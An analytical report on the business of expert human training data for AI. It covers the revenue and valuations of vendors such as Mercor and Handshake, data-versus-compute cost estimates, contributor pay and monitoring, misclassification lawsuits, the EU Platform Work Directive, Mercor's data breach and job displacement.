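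Handshake's revenue figure depends heavily on whether it includes experts' pay. The Information reports in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualised AI revenue rose from between $5 million and $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. It had been $550 million in January. After payments to experts, about $300 million was left. Huxiu reports that at the end of August Handshake's chief executive still put AI revenue at about $1 billion, though he said he could already see $2 billion ahead. The public figures therefore don't show whether the business kept growing over the summer.

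Valuations are the weakest guide to current spending on data. Mercor's is ten times its annualised revenue, so investors are paying mostly for expected growth. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* that Snorkel AI, another vendor, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September. The size of a funding round can also overstate how much new money a company has. Mercor's $750 million includes an unknown amount that went to employees selling their shares.

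### Dependence on a few buyers

Model developers supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. These customers can cut their orders quickly, and Palazzolo notes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that they have cut back from time to time. A vendor that pays contributors by the project can reduce that pay, its largest cost, just as quickly, so much of the loss falls on contributors.

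Developers can also hire experts themselves instead of going through a vendor. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Hiring directly avoids the vendor's margin ($396 in the earlier example) and keeps the developer's training plans secret. But the developer then has to find, pay and supervise experts it may need for only a few weeks. Mercor has responded by offering to handle recruitment and management while the customer keeps control of the data and works directly with the experts.

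In China, one vendor told 硅星人 that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba increased their outside purchases in 2026, while Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rarely buys from outside. The estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend $500 million a year with US vendors is weakly sourced, because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for environments.

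### Mercor's own AI bill

In November, Foody wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. Those salaries exclude pay for the tens of thousands of contractors who write and check data, and including it would change the comparison greatly.

With $2 billion of revenue and a 33% gross margin, Mercor would have $660 million a year for salaries, inference and everything else. If it isn't losing money, it can spend at most roughly $165 million on salaries and $495 million on inference. Contractors would receive about $1.33 billion, more than two and a half times the maximum for inference. A fast-growing start-up may well be losing money, in which case it could spend more on salaries and inference.

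The statement is therefore good evidence that Mercor relies heavily on AI to organise experts, but not that AI has replaced them. Foody says the spending makes the team better at its work, but not what the models do. Some of the money may go to AI interviews or to testing whether tasks defeat current models, and those costs would grow with the amount of human work. He also suggests that a similar ratio across the economy would point to nearly double-digit GDP growth, which doesn't follow from how one company divides its budget.

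Handshake's automatic grader, Gandalf, is more direct evidence of automation. It works in the same environment as the agent it grades and chooses which files to inspect. In Handshake's own test, the cheapest version of Gandalf cost about $42 and reached an F1 score of 0.633, where 1 would mean no missed or false detections. The best competing method cost about $422 and scored 0.604. Gandalf still makes too many mistakes to work without people.

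### Is data more expensive than computing?

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang, 2025) compares the combined 2024 revenue of large labelling companies with the cost of computing for six leading models released that year. The data cost 3.1 times as much. Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold, and they attribute most of the data growth to Mercor. Mercor was then much too small to have that effect on the industry's total, so the 88-fold figure is probably an average of the companies' growth rates.

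The comparison counts almost all of the labelling companies' revenue but very little of the spending on computing. The revenue includes work for other customers, and some of it may be counted twice, since Mercor once supplied Scale with more than a thousand engineers. The computing cost covers only the final training runs of six models, leaving out failed runs, experiments and data centre construction. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they exclude research and capital spending.

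Zhu and Kang also examined two models whose computing costs are public. One of them, the Chinese reasoning model MiniMax-M1, needed about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training samples. At an assumed $100 a sample, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. They point out that the data would still cost more than the computing at $10 a sample. But it would be cheaper if the average sample cost less than about $3.57, which is possible for a dataset with many public problems and automatically generated answers.

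Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, try to put a price on the human labour behind all of a model's training data, including the books, papers and web pages that developers seldom pay for. A high estimate therefore doesn't mean developers spend much on data.

Barber and Denain offer a more useful comparison of actual budgets. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. These are plans at two companies of different sizes, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap. Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data*, estimates that all developers together spend about $7 billion a year with data vendors. If he is right, that total is well under half of OpenAI's projected computing budget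 for research and development.

### Do cheap tasks waste computing power?

Even when data is the smaller cost overall, a bad task can waste a lot of computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much. They assumed that an attempt at a task would soon produce 500,000 tokens, that a million tokens cost $15, and that the model makes 64 attempts. Training on the task once then costs

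$$0.5 \times \$15 \times 64 = \$480$$

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. The three authors predicted in August 2025 that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, develops environments and training data, so it would benefit if customers accepted that price.

In a hypothetical example, a cheap task costs $100 and 30% of such tasks turn out to be unusable after training, while a carefully checked task costs $600 and 10% are unusable.

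| Task | Cost per usable task with $240 of computing | With $2,400 of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $486 | $3,571 |
| Carefully checked | $933 | $3,333 |

The cheap task is the better purchase when computing costs less than about $1,650 per task. Above that, checking saves more than it costs, even without counting the harm a faulty task can do to the model. But the example doesn't support the further claim that spending on data should rise in proportion to spending on computing, because once nearly all the tasks work, paying more for each one saves little.

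The $2,400 is also uncertain. The $15 is what a customer paid to use the Grok 4 model, and a developer's own cost is lower. The stated reason for using the customer price is that it measures the income the developer gives up, but this is right only if the developer could have sold all that computing power. If the true cost were a third of the price, the total would fall to $800 and the cheap tasks would be the better choice in the example. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an estimate of $10 to $1,000 of computing for a hard software task, though one commenter thought this was far too low. A few months after the Mechanize forecast, Barber and Denain found prices that were mostly below it.

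### Will the demand last?

Developers may need experts only once for each skill. 硅星人 reports that a developer who buys 100,000 items may turn them into 300,000 by varying them, and has no reason to buy the same material again. A vendor that has covered one branch of law therefore has to move on to another. Barber and Denain's interviewees say a developer may also drop a single task once the model succeeds in about 70% of its attempts.

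Vendors argue that better models create more demand for expert data because developers start to train them for harder work. Handshake's chief executive says this is already happening in software. DePue adds that the last improvements may be the most valuable, since a model that can do 99% of a job still needs a person. A dataset that takes a model from 99% to 100% could be worth far more than one that takes it from 50% to 51%.

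Mathematics and programming were the first subjects to get many training tasks, so they offer an early test. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Demand for programming tasks remained strong, but developers now wanted them to include project-management software and other parts of an engineer's work. Both views therefore seem partly right. Demand can fade once models do well on a narrow kind of problem, but it can last much longer in a profession where harder, more realistic work is still worth automating.

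Rising vendor revenue doesn't necessarily mean that developers are getting more data, because the price per item can also rise. If the acceptance rate for experts' work falls from 60% to 30%, experts work twice as many hours to produce the same amount of accepted data, and the developer pays twice as much for it. Vendors' sales and demand for experts can therefore both grow while each dollar buys less data. At some point, another item will cost more than the resulting improvement in the model is worth.

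Vendors say that laboratories still lack most of the data they need. In Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, 29 benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 job tasks, or about 5%. A Mercor vice-president told 硅星人 that leading laboratories have only 2% to 5% of the data they need. Mercor sells this data, so it has an incentive to overstate the shortage. A task without a public benchmark may also still have plenty of private training data.

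Buying enough data to cover all 923 occupations on Mercor's map once would cost roughly $11 billion to $110 billion, or about 1.5 to 16 years of spending at DePue's estimate of $7 billion a year. This assumes that each occupation needs 10,000 to 100,000 items at $1,190 each. Model trainers told 硅星人 that this many good items can bring a model to quite a high level in some specialist fields. The total would be higher if several developers bought separate data, and lower if skills carried over from one occupation to another.

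Demand could therefore last for years even if experts had to teach each skill only once. But they would have to do much more than that for spending to reach DePue's forecast of more than $100 billion a year by 2030. Developers may also learn to use less data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that progress in AI software consists of reaching the same abilities with less computing and less data, so faster progress wouldn't necessarily require more and more data. Experts also face competition from cheaper sources. Ooak licenses companies' existing data, and the Chinese vendor Humanlaya looks for the records of bankrupt firms that once had about 100 employees.

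Other businesses could provide steadier demand than model developers, because their procedures differ and keep changing. Mercor told potential investors that its revenue would reach nearly $69 billion in 2030, with 57%, or about $39 billion, from the 2,000 largest companies and less than a third from model developers. In the first half of 2026, all of Mercor's customers other than model developers brought in about $55 million, an annual rate of about $110 million. Sales to large companies would have to grow at least 350-fold from that rate to meet the projection.

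## Pay, working conditions and legal disputes

Mercor pays contributors about two-thirds of its revenue, but individual earnings are hard to estimate from that share. Vendors advertise their highest rates, and contributors lose income to pauses, unpaid tests and rejected work.

### What the work pays

In November 2025 Surge offered start-up chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In October 2026 EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reported lower maximum rates for other specialists. The table compares such advertised rates with an average and a rate that workers actually received.

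| Work | Hourly rate | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up chief executives and venture capitalists, Surge | up to $1,000 | advertised maximum, 2025 |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | advertised maximum, 2026 |
| Medical secretaries, film directors and private detectives, Mercor | $20 to $185 | advertised range, 2025 |
| All Mercor contributors | $95 | company average, 2026 |
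| Tagging Instagram videos, Mercor | $21, later $16 | what workers received, 2025 |

Pay varies very widely among contractors. EconoTimes mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor earned in a week. Mercor pays out $4 million a day, which averages about $930 a week for each of the roughly 30,000 people who work for it weekly. Most of them probably receive less, because a few highly paid specialists raise the average.

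Pay outside the US is less well documented. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, four freelance journalists describe taking AI work. Those in the US and Canada earned more from it than from journalism, while those in Germany and India usually earned less. This difference may be due more to the kind of job than to the country. The journalists in North America had steady jobs at Meta and xAI, while the one in Germany worked by the hour for a start-up and the one in India, Bisma Farooq, received a commission for each task.

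A contributor can find her real hourly rate by dividing her pay by all the hours the work took:

$$w_{\text{real}} = \frac{w\,h_{\text{paid}}}{h_{\text{paid}} + h_{\text{unpaid}}}$$

A hypothetical copywriter on $45 an hour bills 20 hours in a week. She also spends four hours waiting for tasks, three on applications and tests, and three finishing tasks after their time limit. Those 10 hours are unpaid, so she earns $900 for 30 hours, or $30 an hour. As a US contractor, she also owes the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which costs her about another $2 an hour. Rejected work can also reduce her hourly pay. If a project pays $100 for each accepted task, each task takes two hours and reviewers reject 40% of her work, she earns $30 an hour instead of $50.

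Most public evidence on how often this happens comes from interviews. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, but he doesn't say how he found them. People with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. Still, nearly all the workers said that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as a project went on.

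### Closures and pay cuts

Katya, the marketing writer who found Mercor through LinkedIn, had worked on her first project for two days when Mercor paused it. A few days later, a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money for the first and last month's rent on a flat. The television writer Ruth Fowler describes a similar experience in an essay excerpted by Longreads. Between February and April 2026, companies hired her for and fired her from seven projects across four platforms. Each time, the Slack channel and shared documents disappeared.

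Surge's contributors use the phrase "the dash of death" for logging in to find a dashboard with no tasks. One of them, a Texan with a master's degree in divinity who was teaching voice models to respond with the right amount of feeling, also found that the support button no longer worked.

The best-documented pay cut followed the closure of Musen, a Mercor project for Meta with about 5,000 workers. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor closed the project on 11 November 2025 because of "project scope changes". Mercor soon offered the same people work on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour, down from $21 on Musen. Workers told Dzieza that the job was identical. The new rate was 50 cents below California's minimum wage at the time. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in states with a minimum wage above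 $16, but that people there who were already on the project could continue at that rate.

Some of the instability arises because developers order data in batches. New instructions often make tasks slower after the vendor has quoted a price, so the vendor cuts pay or shortens the time limit. Much of this instability falls on contributors because vendors don't pay them while they wait for work. A small retainer, or a minimum payment when a project ends early, would give vendors a reason to recruit fewer people or warn them sooner.

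Mercor says that project work can pause or end at any time as a client's needs change, that it gives as much notice as possible, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The first point fairly describes the contract. But workers on Musen had a specific reason to expect the work to continue, since Mercor had told them that the project would last until the end of the year.

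### Monitoring and secrecy

Mercor requires contributors to run a program called Insightful, which tracks their time to the second and records what they do on the computer. Mercor can deduct time that the program classifies as unproductive. Contributors who stop typing for a few minutes get a message asking whether they have been working.

Chris, a reality-television producer, saw colleagues post on Slack that a difficult task had taken them longer than the target, and by the next day they were gone. He began switching Insightful off while he read instructions and finishing slow tasks without pay. If workers hide the hours a task takes, the vendor's records also become inaccurate, so managers will think the target is realistic and may lower it again.

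The hours can also be erratic. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, would get a message at seven in the evening saying that tasks had arrived, then race to complete as many as she could before other workers took them. She found it degrading to lose pay for going to the toilet or stretching a sore back. Other workers complained about managers in their twenties who had little experience in the fields they supervised. When Chris's colleagues asked for guidance, one manager replied with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and told them to use their judgment.

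A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the software keeps contractors from cutting corners, and that some had used AI to rate the output of AI models (Tangermann, 2026, *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*). But the retail expert turned to chatbots after managers cut her time limit, so stricter timing can encourage the cheating that the software is meant to prevent.

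Contributors usually know the customer only as "the client". If they find out who it is, they aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. Some worry so much about breaking their confidentiality agreements that they invent new names for project codenames on public forums, calling a project named Raven "Poe", for example. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, argues that this secrecy holds down pay because contributors can't use their experience to ask for more if they can't prove it.

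Developers have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since the data they order reveals where a model is weak, but they can keep that secret without hiding a contributor's whole work history. For example, a vendor could certify that a lawyer had completed 200 contract-law tasks to a high standard without naming the customer or describing the tasks.

### People who value the work

The same terms suit some people well. Melania Poonacha, a paediatric hospital doctor in San Francisco, works ten hours a week for Mercor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). A playwright told Dzieza they were making $10,000 a month. One chemist found work demonstrating poker and singing as well as chemistry. Even Katya enjoyed her first project, which she said felt like a real job.

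Some workers value the experience as much as the money. Khaleda Khan, the Canadian journalist, used her reporting skills at xAI to trace how the Grok chatbot had come to make false statements about politics and crime. Darius Osborne, an American journalist, felt he wasn't using his journalism skills at all, but his wages from Meta let him keep freelancing. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes workers who see training AI as perhaps the only way to stay relevant as automation spreads.

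Contributors' experience of the work often depends on whether they have another income. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists full-time employees with side jobs alongside laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates. When work pauses, a hospital doctor loses some extra money, but a screenwriter can be left with no income. Vendors could easily ask contributors whether they rely on the work for most of their income, and the results would be more informative than an average hourly rate.

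### Employee or contractor?

Most of the workers in these accounts are independent contractors. In California, an employee has a right to the minimum wage, overtime pay, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses, while a contractor mainly has whatever the contract promises. USC Viterbi's *Handshake AI Initiative*, a university careers page, mixed up the two, telling students both that they would be "1099 contractors", after the tax form for the self-employed, and that Handshake would be their employer.

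What the contract calls someone does not settle the question. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove all three parts of its *ABC test*:

- **A:** the company doesn't control how the person works, either under the contract or in practice.
- **B:** the work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C:** the person has an established independent business of the same kind.

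If a doctor writes medical rubrics for a data vendor, time-tracking software and detailed instructions make part A hard for the vendor to prove. On part B, the vendor could argue that it only runs a marketplace, but its income comes from selling the rubrics. Part C is also doubtful because, even if the doctor has her own practice, treating patients is not the same kind of work as writing rubrics.

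California exempts some licensed professionals, including practising lawyers and doctors who provide medical services to or through a health-care organisation. For them, courts use the older Borello test, under which they weigh many factors and companies have more room to classify workers as contractors. A lawyer who writes rubrics may not be practising law in this sense, so the exemption might not apply to her. Federal wage law also uses a more flexible test, based on whether the worker is in business for herself or depends economically on the company.

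### Where the US cases stand

The case against Scale AI has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of contributors' computers, docked their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale denied the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Because the parties settled before trial, no court decided whether those people were employees.

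The table gives the main claims and the latest reported stage of each dispute.

| Company | Main claim | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | contributors were really employees | $12.5 million settlement with preliminary court approval |
| Surge AI | the same, with unpaid overtime and training | class action filed in May 2025, no reported settlement |
| Mercor | the same, in three class actions | pending in March 2026 |
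| Mercor, in Texas | it misclassified more than 30,000 workers | Mercor asked for arbitration in June 2026 |
| Handshake | it withheld contractors' pay | individual suits; one contractor reportedly received the money |

Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* sets out the claims against Scale and Surge. The firm represents the workers, so it has an interest in presenting their claims strongly. It says its clients described unpaid training and tasks that paid nothing if not finished within an unrealistic time limit. One worker has sued over a Mercor project, alleging that after he accepted it he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk losing access to the platform. In a separate suit, contributors to Scale's Outlier platform say they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support.

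The Texas case shows how arbitration can obstruct any such suit. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the claim that Mercor used contractor status to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. A month later, Mercor argued that the worker had to take the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the court, usually for one worker at a time. Few people would spend months pursuing a few hundred dollars alone, so sending the dispute to arbitration could protect Mercor even if its contractors have a strong case.

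The Handshake dispute is over pay for finished work. Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding* reports that five contractors on OpenAI projects said Handshake suspended their accounts without warning between December and January. Handshake cited discrepancies in their credentials, slow work and work done outside the US. McCormack Law Firm, which is not involved in the case, notes in *Locked Out of Work and Left Unpaid* that some contractors had already worked dozens of hours and had no meaningful way to appeal. Handshake has good reason to reject data from someone who lied about a qualification, but slow work is a much weaker reason to pay nothing, especially if the company has kept the work.

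Classifying workers as employees would not resolve every complaint about pay and conditions. In May 2025 the US Labor Department dropped its investigation of Scale, and Gazetteer SF reported on a new suit by a former full-time employee of the company. She alleged that Scale's software did not count time she spent in meetings and on calls, and that she got no meal or rest breaks.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

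EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers work done entirely online as well as delivery and driving. It applies to any platform, wherever it is based, that organises paid work by people in the EU at a customer's request and uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. A US data vendor that recruits a translator in Spain and tracks her time with software would therefore probably be covered.

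The directive creates a presumption of employment, but a worker has to do more to trigger it than in California. She must first point to facts that suggest direction and control, as her country's law defines them. The platform then has to prove that she is not an employee. The result could differ between Spain and Poland, for example, because each country keeps its own definition of employment.

Some protections also apply to people who are truly self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. If an automated system made or supported a decision to suspend an account or refuse payment, the platform must give written reasons, and the worker can demand a review and a reply within two weeks. The platform may not collect data while someone is neither working nor offering to work, and it must provide a way for workers to contact one another privately. Mercor, by contrast,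 switched off direct messages between workers on Nova.

Surge would have difficulty justifying unexplained empty dashboards under these rules, though it could still end a project when a customer cancels an order. The rules may have little direct effect on the industry at first. Mercor says 80% of its contractors are in the US, and vendors can often recruit where the rules don't apply.

### The Mercor data breach

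The software that monitors contributors also creates records that thieves can steal. The data exposed in Mercor's March 2026 breach allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class actions by late April. One suit alleges that the breach affected more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*.

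The early complaints mostly accuse Mercor of negligence. ComplianceHub.Wiki connects the breach to LiteLLM, a tool that companies use to send requests to different AI models, so the weakness may have started outside Mercor's software. A later suit alleges that, before the breach, Mercor shared background checks with partners, passed data from contractors' computers to clients and used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes the claims in the lawsuits and calls them speculative.

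The workers want compensation, credit monitoring and independent security audits. They may not get much money. In the largest US data-breach settlements between 2018 and 2021, companies typically paid $1 to $5 per person. At that rate, Mercor would pay 40,000 people at most $200,000 in total, though smaller cases can pay more per person. Workers can't replace their faces the way they can replace a stolen credit card, and long recordings of their voices could help someone impersonate them.

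Meta's pause of its contract was a much larger penalty than that. Even so, Dina reported in July that Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice its valuation before the breach. It raised money at that valuation in November. Vendors may therefore have little market incentive to collect less data. Mercor could, for instance, delete interview recordings after making a hiring decision, or record working time without taking screenshots.

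### Documents from past employers

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI and Handshake asked contractors for real files from past or current jobs, including spreadsheets, presentations and code repositories. Contractors had to include the request that led to each file, such as a manager's instructions. OpenAI gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to remove private or proprietary information.

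Such files are valuable because they contain details that an expert inventing a fictional company might leave out. But an employer usually owns what its staff produce at work, and removing names doesn't change that. If a consultant deletes a client's name from a spreadsheet, the formulas may still reveal how the client sets its prices. She also may not know which details her former employer considers secret.

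Handshake made the condition explicit in its job advertisement *Professional Document Contributor* (2026), which offers up to $30,000 for documents that people "own or are authorized to share". This is an improvement, but it leaves the contributor to decide whether she has permission. If she is wrong, her former employer could sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, while the developer can say that she promised the files were hers. It would be safer to license files from the company that owns them, as Ooak does.

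Confidential material can also leak by accident. A lawyer who does data work on the laptop she uses for her main job may have a client's contract open when the monitoring software takes a screenshot. One of the suits against Mercor alleges that its clients' models may have been trained on material that belonged to other companies.

### Training a possible replacement

Many contributors believe they are helping to automate their own professions. An Emmy-winning documentary-maker said he felt he had been "handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave". Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, lost 85% of her work within a year, which she blames on generative AI. The only jobs she could find that matched her skills were in AI training.

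Vendors can reply that nobody has to accept the work. They also offer it to people whom other employers have turned away, and most contributors would be worse off without it. But a person can agree to work freely and still have very little power over its terms. When Mercor cut the rate for Musen's workers, some stayed because they had rent to pay. Their decision is good evidence that $16 an hour was better than their alternatives, but it does little to show that the rate was fair.

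The automotive journalist Peter Valdes-Dapena, who critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor, told the Wall Street Journal that AI development would continue if he stopped. The same is true of almost every other contributor, but the qualified people in a small specialism could demand better terms together. The economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT proposes union-like organisations that would own data collectively, so that companies couldn't play individual sellers off against one another. He compares expert contributors to self-employed weavers whom machines pushed into factories, where they worked longer hours for less money until unions and regulation set limits.

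Data workers who organise would face legal obstacles in the US. Federal labour law protects collective bargaining by employees but not by independent contractors, and contractors who agree on a common price risk being accused of price-fixing. Confidentiality agreements also make organising harder. Vendors could also recruit in another country. Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, thinks this makes data workers easier to replace than Uber drivers, who have to be in the city where they work.

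Royalties would deal with a different complaint, that experts get a single payment for work a developer may use for years. Suppose that the 1,928 tasks in Mercor's published experiment raise a model's success rate by 11.2 percentage points, that customers use the model for 100 million similar tasks, and that each extra success earns the developer $10. The gain would be worth $112 million. A 5% royalty would come to about $2,900 for each training task, compared with the $380 an expert earned per item in the earlier price example. If customers used the model for only a million tasks, the royalty would be $29. (The usage, earnings and royalty rate are invented.)

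A contributor who needs rent money might reasonably prefer a higher fee now to a share of uncertain future income. Measuring how much one rubric contributed to a model would also be difficult, but a developer could avoid that problem by paying into a common fund and dividing it according to hours of accepted work. The screenwriters' union negotiated a similar system of residuals, which are payments for the reuse of films and programmes.

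### Evidence on displacement

Several workers who train AI lost earlier jobs to it. Chris used to draft episodes of a television series, and later learned that the company was using ChatGPT instead. Ernest taught online until his employer replaced him with a chatbot, and now marks the start and end of speech in audio clips. These accounts show that AI has displaced some workers, but not how common this is, because a reporter looking for people who train AI will meet many whose careers have gone badly.

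Broader figures are harder to interpret. Handshake's job postings fell while hiring was weak across the US economy, so AI may explain only part of the drop. Tangermann cites an MIT estimate that current AI could do work now done by more than 20 million Americans, but displacement also depends on whether employers adopt it and what their staff do next. The same article cites a Carnegie Mellon test in which the best models failed 70% of office tasks. That result is now out of date, given the 84% score on Mercor's test of professional work.

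The claim that AI training creates new careers is also open to question. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum forecast of 78 million more jobs worldwide by 2030, with the fastest growth in jobs such as farm work, delivery driving and construction, mainly because of demographic change. Mercor has 30,000 weekly workers, equivalent to less than 0.1% of the forecast increase.

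Individual contributors may also run out of things to teach the models. A linguist with a master's degree wrote three or four rubrics a week for most of a year, on obscure theories and Indigenous languages. By late 2025 the models could find the right papers on almost anything he asked, and he struggled to complete one rubric a week. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. New listings were for doctors, teachers and human-resources managers, and five months later he was still out of work.

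None of this isolates the effect of expert training data on employment. Economists could measure that effect by comparing employment in occupations for which developers bought a lot of data with employment in similar occupations for which they bought little, before and after the purchases. Vendors know how many hours they bought from each profession and could publish the yearly totals without naming customers.
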